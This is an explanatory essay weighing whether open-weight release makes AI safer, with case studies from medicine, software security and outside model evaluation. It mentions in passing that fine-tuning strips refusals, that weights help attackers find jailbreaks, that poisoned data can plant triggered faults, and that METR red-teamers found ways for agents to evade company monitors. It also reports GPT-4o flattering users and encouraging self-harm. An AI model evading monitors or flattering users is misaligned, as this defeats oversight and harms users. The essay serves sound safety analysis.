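# Does open release make AI safer? Scrutiny, misuse, misinformation and medical use

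## What open release is and what the safety claim says

Open release means publishing an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that anyone can download, run and change it. The usual alternative is hosted access, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and other people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Advocates of open release argue that it makes AI safer because more people can look for faults. Critics respond that it also helps people who want to cause harm, and that nobody can undo a release.

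This dispute affects, for example, a hospital whose doctors want a language model to draft discharge letters and suggest diagnoses. The hospital can download a model and run it on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building and no outside company can alter the model or switch it off. Or it can rent a model from a company that keeps control of it, watches for misuse and repairs faults when it finds them, but patient records then go to that company's servers.

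Some of the world's largest hospitals have already installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its work. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) reports 58 installations at 48 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals, based on the hospitals' public announcements. The first dated from 10 February 2025, within weeks of the model's release, and 36 more followed in the next month. Hospitals described 37 of the 58 as private installations and did not specify the arrangement for the rest. They intended 35 of the 58 to help with diagnosis. Only 21 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before the model went into use, although hospitals may have done more testing than they announced.

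Whether a hospital can run a downloaded model depends on the model's size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of its two downloadable models runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, and the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is about 24 times the size of the larger OpenAI model, and few hospitals could run it. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on its *Kimi K3* page, lists eleven providers that rent out access to it, so a hospital can also use a downloadable model without running it. The hospital then gives up the privacy of using its own machines, but it can switch providers or take the model in-house if the first provider is unsatisfactory.

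### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

The hospital's download is mainly a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Anyone with such a file and a program to run it has a working copy of the model.

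They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that new drafts follow its house style. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model helps with harmful requests can make it stop refusing them.

That habit is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights. OpenAI, for example, removed hazardous biological material from the training text of its gpt-oss models and then taught them to refuse a wide range of requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Developers can filter each question and answer, use staff and software to watch for suspicious accounts, and close those accounts.

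When a developer releases a model's weights, only the safeguards built into the model go with them. The filters, the monitoring and the ability to cut off a user stay on the developer's servers and do not cover downloaded copies. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss will in some cases have to rebuild the protections that surround its hosted models. A hospital that runs its own copy therefore needs its own filters and logs, and someone assigned to read those logs, but a person who intends to misuse the model will run it without these protections.

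Some built-in safeguards are also more durable than others. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with advice from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that malicious users can undo safety training in a downloaded model relatively easily. Leaving harmful material out of the training data is harder to undo, by a factor of ten in one comparison they cite, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. But this may also remove some useful knowledge, which can be hard to separate from harmful material in biology and medicine.

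### What developers publish

Models can be partly open, although people often speak of them as either open or closed. Most of the argument about safety depends on exactly what the developer has published, and three cases cover most models in use.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | Yes, or enough detail to rebuild it |
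| Who can fine-tune it | Customers, if the developer offers this | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who runs filters and monitoring | The developer | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
| Examples | Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) | Llama 4 (Meta), Kimi K3 (Moonshot), gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI), Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) |

Bengio and colleagues divide access more finely, into seven levels. The closed levels range from models that outsiders cannot use at all, to models available through chat apps and APIs, to services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving a copy. At the open end, they distinguish models released with weights, data and code but with restrictions on use from those released without restrictions.

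Two other arrangements can overlap with the categories in the table. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few groups first and to everyone later, if tests allow it. Structured access lets vetted outsiders study or use a model under set conditions without the developer publishing its weights. Both matter to the safety claim because they allow some independent scrutiny, meaning testing or inspection by people the developer neither employs nor directs, before the model is released for public download or without such a release.

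The phrase "open source" causes the most confusion. It has a settled meaning in software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Nobody can seriously study or modify a system without the materials that went into it, so the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

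The last requirement was a compromise. The Open Source Initiative expects developers to release all the training data they can lawfully share, but accepts a full description of the rest. A model trained partly on confidential patient records could qualify, provided its developer described where the records came from and how it selected and processed them. The Initiative defends this by arguing that very few systems could comply with a stricter rule. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, consider it too loose, and count a model as fully transparent only if the developer publishes all or most of the data. The difference matters to a medical user who wants to know whether a model learned a false claim about vaccines, because they can search for the claim in a published dataset but not in a description of one.

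Many models advertised as open source would fail either test. The European Open Source AI Index is a public database that grades models on their data, code, documentation and licences. Its editors complain that Meta markets its Llama models as open source although very little about them is open except the weights, which the editors call "the most inscrutable component". Llama's licence also restricts use. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but described the training data only as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

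Models vary widely in how open they are. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* awards up to 18 points and rescales the total to 100. Six points are for how freely people can obtain and use a model, and twelve are for what its developer discloses about data and methods. In early December 2026, Olmo 3 and Apertus shared the top score of 89, or 16 points. They lost the other two because their data licences require users to credit the source. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 83, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano scored 6, or one point. A developer that gave its weights away without conditions and disclosed nothing else would get 33. The index measures only openness, so a high score is not evidence that a model's answers are true or its safeguards sound.

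A developer that publishes a model's weights may still withhold other information about it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they reveal, found that openness and transparency tend to go together but that one does not guarantee the other, and that training data remains obscure across the industry. Besides secrecy, developers have a legal reason to withhold training data. Zingg and colleagues point out that text taken from the internet can contain copyrighted and personal material, and that publishing it makes it easy for anyone to find that material and sue.

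### Why nobody can take a release back

People copy downloaded models like any other file, and there is no way to delete every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined misuser, who can look for another site that has the model or for someone who kept a copy.

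Repairs face the same difficulty. If a company finds that its hosted model gives a dangerous answer about drug interactions, it can change the model or add a filter on its servers, and every customer gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Meanwhile, other developers will have built products on the faulty version, and those products will have the same fault. Such faults can spread widely because use is concentrated in a small number of models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads.

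A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, when it knows more, but one that releases it now cannot take it back. This is a reason to test models before release and to release them in stages. However, researchers and hospitals go without the model while the developer waits. A closed model also may not stay closed, because thieves may take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

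Permanence has an advantage for the hospital. A supplier can retire a rented model or change it overnight, after which the hospital's earlier tests may no longer apply. A downloaded copy will behave the same next year as it did when the hospital tested it. Zingg and colleagues, who are sceptical of most security claims for openness, accept that this independence from the supplier is a benefit, at least for users with enough computing power to run the model themselves.

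### The claim and the case against it

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hosted the best-known version of the safety claim, the 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. Its central claim is that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The signatories expect openness to let independent researchers study what models can do and where they go wrong, help regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the field. They also warn that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

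The document is more careful than its slogan. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but say the same is true of proprietary technology. They call for a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", and say they disagree about how developers should release open-source AI, so someone could sign it and still oppose the publication of a particular model. The signatories include people whose companies publish models, such as Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and people with no such stake, such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

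The statement's only evidence, though, is an appeal to past experience with technology. It cites no study or measurement, and it makes no specific claim about misinformation or medicine. Extending the argument to those areas requires separate support.

Mozilla (2024) made the safety case for open release to the American government in a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The letter urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. More than twenty companies sent US policymakers a similar appeal in July 2026, and medical researchers, in groups led by Toma and by Riedemann, have argued for open models in health care. The Open Source Initiative holds that users who receive only the weights may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a model, so most of what companies now publish is not open enough to deliver the safety benefit.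 If that is right, evidence in favour of fully open models does not necessarily apply to Llama or Kimi.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early statement of the opposing case, points out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model for a malicious purpose, without a provider to refuse or report them. Attackers can also study the weights to find jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and use them against unmodified copies. According to the paper, removing a filter is much easier than giving a model a new dangerous ability, which takes a suitable dataset, computing power and roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning.

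Zingg and colleagues dispute the comparison with software on which the claim rests. Programmers have long held that with enough independent reviewers, someone will spot every bug. That works, they argue, because people write code to be read, users can easily check that a program comes from the published code, and a programmer who finds a bug can usually fix it. People cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. The training data is too vast to inspect closely, and a few poisoned documents in it can be enough to plant a hidden fault. Training twice on the same data gives different weights, so outsiders cannot confirm that a model came from the materials published with it. If they find a fault, there is not yet an easy and robust way to patch it. Even so, Zingg and colleagues do not recommend closed models in every case. They conclude that no level of transparency is always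 best, and that better tools could change the balance.

Advocates and critics of open release both accept that more people can examine an open model and that some will abuse it, but they disagree about the size of each effect. The advocates have a strong case if outsiders often find serious faults and users get the repairs, especially when the model adds little to what attackers already have. Their case is weak for a model that gives attackers something new and whose faults remain after they are discovered. Even if researchers can't interpret a model's weights, they can learn a great deal by asking it thousands of questions and checking the answers. They can also test a closed model this way, as far as the company permits.

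### Errors, misinformation and disinformation

The claim that open models spread fewer falsehoods combines several problems that openness may affect in different ways. If a model gives a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller for a small child, the error is unintentional. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model makes up something plausible but untrue. If the parent believes the answer and posts it in a forum, it becomes misinformation, which is false information regardless of intent. Disinformation is misinformation that someone creates or spreads to deceive, as when a campaigner uses a model to write hundreds of invented accounts of vaccine injuries.

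Bengio and colleagues also separate the causes, classing reliability problems as malfunction and manipulation as malicious use. The remedies differ too. Open release could plausibly reduce unintended errors, because outsiders can measure them and a hospital can fine-tune its copy on better examples. It could also leave old errors in circulation wherever people keep running an outdated copy. A more accurate model does not help against a campaigner who wants false text, and open weights free him from the provider's filters and monitoring. How far a falsehood spreads depends mostly on people and platforms, which limits what any form of release can do about it.

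### Five questions inside one claim

The claim that open release makes AI safer is therefore too broad to test as it stands. It covers at least five questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Can outsiders inspect the model? Weights allow some kinds of examination, and training data and code allow others. A closed model may permit a certain amount through structured access.
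2. Do outsiders find faults, and do the fixes reach users? A fault that researchers publish, and that the developer corrects in the next version, still affects a hospital that runs last year's copy.
3. How much do attackers gain? The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. It is usually smaller than the total harm someone could do with the model, particularly where similar models are already public, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can still add up to a large increase.
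4. Do fewer falsehoods circulate? Accuracy on a test bears on honest errors. It reveals little about deliberate deception, or about what people end up reading and believing.
5. Are patients safer? OpenAI reports that its larger gpt-oss model nearly matches o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, on a test built from realistic health conversations, and states in the same passage that neither gpt-oss model is intended for diagnosis or treatment. A good score describes what a model wrote in a test. Whether patients come to less harm depends also on which tasks the hospital gives it, who checks its answers, and what the staff would have done without it.

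## How to check whether outside scrutiny finds and fixes faults

Advocates of open software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". A bug that baffles one reader of a program's source code may be obvious to another. Opponents answer that attackers can read the code too, which raises the question of whether defenders or attackers gain more.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

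The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), showed that under ideal conditions, opening a system's code helps attackers and defenders equally. He began with a rule from safety engineering that people must test a large program for at least 100,000 hours if it is to run that long between failures. Testers find the frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. After ten minutes they might find a bug that appears every ten minutes, and after half an hour one that appears every 42 minutes.

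Suppose a bug causes E failures per hour of testing. The chance that it is still hidden after t hours is e^(−Et), which shrinks fast for bugs that cause frequent failures and slowly for those that cause rare ones. In a large program, all the bugs still hidden after t hours together cause about K/t failures per hour, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the code before testing. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours. Another 10,000 hours of testing halves that rate.

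The failure rate falls as 1/t because of the mix of bugs in a typical program. In a later version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson sketches a proof that the number of bugs with failure rate E is roughly proportional to 1/E. A program then has about as many bugs that appear once every 10 to 100 hours as once every 100 to 1,000 hours. Each bug adds E × e^(−Et) to the failure rate. Multiplying this by K/E, the density of such bugs, gives K × e^(−Et), and summing over all values of E gives K/t.

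Without the source code, testers can only try inputs and see what happens, so each bug takes λ times as long to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, the ten-minute bug takes 50 minutes to find and the 42-minute bug takes three and a half hours. In 10,000 hours, testers remove as many bugs as they would have removed in 2,000 hours with the code. But attackers without the code are slowed by the same factor.

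The closed program has had t/λ hours of useful testing, so an attacker with the code would find bugs at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ) = λK/t. An attacker without the code is λ times slower, so finds bugs at a rate of λK/t ÷ λ = K/t, the same as for the open program. The table gives the results for K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, including the two cases in which only one side has the code.

| Who has the source code | Useful testing by defenders | Average time for an attacker to find a bug |
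|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 hours | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The closed program has more bugs left than the open one, but attackers need just as long to find one. That time changes when testers and attackers have unequal access to the code. If a company tests with the code and keeps it from everyone else, attackers need five times as long. Thieves who steal code that people have tested only from the outside need just 2,000 hours.

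If the company publishes such code itself, attackers have the same advantage for a while. Defenders can use the code too, but they need another 8,000 hours of testing with it before attackers again need 10,000 hours to find a bug. Anderson calls such effects transients, because K/t describes only the long run.

### What upsets the balance

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally safe requires a program with many unrelated bugs, testers who come across them at random, and developers who fix each bug as soon as someone finds it. He did not claim that it holds in practice. He compares it to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. Real auctions of mobile phone spectrum raised huge sums in Britain but very little in the Netherlands. The theorem is still useful because it helps people work out which of its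 conditions failed.

One condition fails when few people examine a component. Anderson points out that a component's safety depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that testing is boring. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so they are unlikely to study the smartcard drivers in Linux, a free operating system, as closely as a hostile government might. The number of users is a poor guide to scrutiny. When Anderson wrote the later paper, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux. If every user were an equally good tester, Windows should have been that much more reliable, but each system had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson infers that Linux compensated for having fewer users through better code or more effective testing.

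Motivation also affects how many flaws people find. Evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer than competitors or ambitious students do. In the early 1990s, when Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption.

When a system has many rare bugs, the attacker has an advantage that more testing can hardly correct, because the defender has to find every bug and the attacker needs only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. A language model that accepts any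 text may be in a similar position, since users can phrase a harmful request in countless ways and need only one that works.

Finally, a discovery helps defenders only if someone repairs the fault and users install the repair. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time that customers reported them. Customers also put off updates, often with good reason, because an update can break something else. He describes vendors that kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act, and one that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. At the time of the later paper, most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities that already had a repair.

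### The record in software

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source software in how vulnerabilities came to light over time or in how vendors patched them. It compared 17 widely used packages, eight open source and nine closed, using the American government's database of published vulnerabilities. The comparison matched programs that do the same job, such as the web browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. It also made no difference whether an open-source project accepted code from any volunteer or relied on a small controlling team.

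The individual comparisons gave mixed results. Firefox 2 had 167 published vulnerabilities, or one every five days on average, and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, or one every 13 days. The order was reversed for office programs, with 19 for OpenOffice 2 and 99 for Microsoft Office 2003. The web servers Apache 2 and Microsoft's IIS 5 were almost level at 80 and 83. Schryen warns against ranking security by these counts, because they depend on a program's size and how attractive it is to people who look for flaws. Firefox may have had more faults than Internet Explorer, or more people may have found and reported them. Any list of known faults in an AI model is ambiguous in the same way, because its length depends on both the number of faults and how many people find and report them.

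Bugs can also survive for years in public code. Ozment and Schechter, cited by Schryen, found that the vulnerabilities present from the start in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

There is some evidence that attackers exploit flaws in open-source software sooner. The researcher Sam Ransbotham analysed two years of logs from 960 clients of a security company, containing 400 million alerts. According to LinuxInsider, he found that attempts to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software began about three days sooner than for closed software, reached more of the possible targets and were more numerous. This is compatible with Schryen's result, because Schryen counted published flaws rather than attacks. Outsiders may find flaws in open and closed software at similar rates while attackers exploit those in open software sooner. If so, the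 amount of harm depends on how quickly the flaws are repaired.

### How AI models differ from software

Zingg and colleagues object to the comparison with software because nobody can read weights like code and there is no easy way to patch them. These objections affect every step of Anderson's argument. For an AI model, λ varies with the kind of fault. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, an outsider can discover this by questioning it. The weights hardly speed up the search, so λ is close to 1. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, outsiders could question it for years without using that phrase. They would have a better chance of finding the fault with the weights or the training data, although they might still miss it. For faults of this kind, λ could be very large.

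Attackers and defenders also gain different things from open weights. Anderson's factors cancel because openness speeds up both sides' search for bugs equally. But an attacker can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing requests without finding a bug, so the cancellation covers only part of what attackers can do with the weights.

Faults are also harder to repair in AI models than in ordinary software. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that developers find it difficult to remove or substantially change what a model has learned. Further training can introduce new problems, and even fine-tuning on harmless examples can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model. Software patches sometimes create new vulnerabilities too, but a programmer can usually see which lines a patch changes. Fine-tuning can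 alter billions of numbers, so anyone who repairs one fault has to test the whole model again.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how much the form of release matters after someone finds a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

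A copy that nobody updates doesn't meet the last of Anderson's conditions. In the example with 10,000 hours of testing, defenders who suddenly got the code could recover their position with another 8,000 hours of work, but that work does nothing for an old copy. If they publish the faults they find, they may even put the people who run it at greater risk, because attackers no longer have to search. Anderson reports an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities can do more harm than good for this reason. If a program has very many unrelated bugs, removing one hardly protects the people who install the patch, while everyone who doesn't install it becomes an easy target. The argument assumes that attackers would rarely have found the same bug themselves. Schryen cites a study of OpenBSD in which different people tended to find the same bugs,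 which favours disclosure.

However, open weights let users repair faults themselves. Customers of a closed model can only ask the company to act, and Anderson's experience with vendors suggests that some will have to wait. A hospital or university with the weights can fine-tune the model, check the result and share the corrected version. It is hard to find out whether other users adopt it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are modified and redistributed many times, often across borders, and that nobody monitors their use centrally.

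### A procedure for a particular model

Someone who has to judge whether outsiders have made a given model safer can settle the question, at least in part, from the model's record, but not from general arguments about openness. Assembling that record takes four steps.

1. List the faults that outsiders have found in this model, in the model from which its developer built it and in versions that others have derived from it. Leave out anything found by people whom the developer employs or directs. Note also how many independent groups have tested the model, because a short list may mean only that nobody looked.
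2. For each fault, write down the access that the discovery required. Outsiders may have used the model's outputs, its weights, its training data or the developer's internal records. A fault that someone found through outputs alone is weak evidence for publishing weights, since customers of a closed model could have found it in the same way.
3. Find out what the developer did about the fault and how long it took. A promise to investigate, a new warning in the documentation and a corrected model are very different outcomes.
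4. Check whether the correction reached users. For a hosted model, repeat the test that exposed the fault. For a downloaded model, establish which version people are running and whether they have installed the corrected one, including in products that other companies built on it.

Six cases show how different the answers can be.

| Case | What outsiders found | Access they needed | Did a fix reach users? |
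|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, 2021 | It missed two thirds of cases | Outputs and patient outcomes | Partly: Epic revised the model in 2022 |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of self-harm | Outputs | Yes: OpenAI restored the earlier version |
| LAION-5B image dataset, 2023 | Links to child abuse images | Training data | Partly: the publisher cleaned the dataset, but existing models did not change |
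| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Internal patterns linked to steps in its reasoning | Weights | Not applicable: this was basic research rather than a fault report |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, 2026 | Ways for an agent to avoid detection | Access to internal systems | OpenAI reported wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | A public estimate lower than the private evidence suggested | Internal records and interviews | Outsiders published a correction with much of the evidence removed |

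### Faults found through outputs

The sepsis case is the most relevant to hospitals. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although Epic had not published how it worked. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

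Wong and colleagues mainly judged Epic's sepsis model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had told hospitals to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to tune it on their own data.

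Wong and colleagues did all this without seeing inside the model, using its risk scores and their hospital's records of what happened to the patients. Even if Epic had published the weights, a researcher without such records could not have measured how many cases the model missed. A hospital considering an open-weight model should therefore look for tests against patient outcomes, because being able to inspect the weights is no substitute. Secrecy still limited scrutiny, since other groups could study the model only by working with a hospital that had bought it. In the meantime, hospitals had relied on the company's own figures.

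GPT-4o's flattery also appeared in its outputs, and the closed release made it quick to fix. These two cases weaken the argument that outsiders need a model's weights to find serious faults, although both faults were of a kind that shows up in ordinary use.

### Faults found through training data

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, for training image models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained more than 3,200 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. He found many of them by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, and other organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of the links.

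Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its data. Outsiders cannot run the same check on a company that keeps its training images secret, even if they can query its model. Of these cases, this one best supports publishing data as well as weights.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, and many people had downloaded those models. Outside scrutiny therefore corrected the dataset for future models but did not change what existing models had learned.

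Published data does not reveal everything about a model either. Casper and colleagues write that researchers still don't know in general how the contents of training data relate to what a model can do. Models can combine harmless pieces of information into something none of the documents contained. Someone who searches a dataset can find a false claim in it, but has to question the model to learn whether it repeats the claim.

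### What researchers do with weights

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its release in January 2025 gave outsiders the weights of a system close to the best of its time. Casper and colleagues cite the release as one that made independent safety research possible. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used the weights to train sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Goodfire found patterns linked to particular behaviours, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Researchers can strengthen or weaken such a pattern and see how the answers change.

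Nobody could have done this research through DeepSeek's chat service. But explaining how a model backtracks is not the same as finding a dangerous fault, let alone repairing one. Such research may lead to better inspection tools, which would benefit later models more than R1.

The best count of how researchers use weights comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller and colleagues searched for papers published from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Some papers appeared under more than one family, and when each is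 counted once, the figures are 242 of 516. For comparison, they also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, 137 of which used one.

They sorted the uses into eight types.

| Access required | Types of research use |
|---|---|
| Weights, always | Further general training; compression; combining models; measuring performance on hardware; other modifications |
| Weights, in most cases | Fine-tuning; examining a model's internals |
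| Outputs only | Prompting, which covers any test that sends inputs and studies the answers |

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model or see a little of its internal workings, but Miller and colleagues found these services too limited for most studies that need to do these things. They add that companies could offer much more access but have commercial reasons not to. Researchers also cannot repeat experiments on a closed model once the company has retired it.

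These counts show that access to weights allows many more kinds of research. They are weaker evidence that it makes models safer, because Miller and colleagues counted uses of models, not faults or repairs. Compressing a model or timing it on a new chip makes it cheaper to run but seldom reveals a danger. Examining internals, fine-tuning and prompting bear most directly on safety, and prompting does not require weights. The sample also overrepresents models that researchers chose to write about and omits everything that users find but never publish.

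Attention was uneven even within this sample. Of the 100 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed for Mistral, 66 needed its weights, compared with 12 of 100 for Falcon, a family from the United Arab Emirates. Some of this difference may come from papers that mentioned a model without using it, but it still fits Anderson's point that publication allows scrutiny without ensuring it. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so researchers could run them on one or a few graphics processors.

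### What evaluators learn inside a company

Closed companies can also give a few outside evaluators structured access to information that no download contains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, lists on its *Updates* page ten reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, reports or systems between October 2025 and early November 2026. One of the ten concerned an open-weight release, gpt-oss. METR reviewed the methods that OpenAI used to test it for severe risks.

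Two of these projects looked for faults in systems that the public never sees. AI companies use software to monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several ways for an agent to escape notice. OpenAI reported the same month that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Publishing that model's weights would not have allowed outsiders to test the monitoring.

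METR's largest project shows that a company can reveal a lot to evaluators while little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

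Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. The team also relied on evidence that it was not free to publish. METR states at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

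METR could still find fault with what Anthropic had told the public. In a risk report published in August, the company had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. No outsider could have learned this from a published model's weights, because the evidence was in the company's documents and its staff's experience.

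Other researchers could repeat Goodfire's work on R1, but they cannot check METR's result in the same way. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The many-eyes argument depends on people who can correct one another, but here a small team saw the evidence and Anthropic decided how much of it to pass on. METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where the gaps are.

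Anthropic defends this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it shares this information with evaluators who publish their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. These conditions are reasonable, but the company still chooses whom to admit. It could also refuse individual requests during the assessment, although Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it had expected.

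Anyone judging a closed model by such a review needs to know who chose the evaluators, what the company declined to show them, and whether they could publish an unwelcome conclusion. It also helps to know whether a second team has seen the same evidence. These questions matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on the same weights. The harder questions are whether anyone has done so and whether people running older copies received the fix.

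## How to estimate the misuse that a release adds

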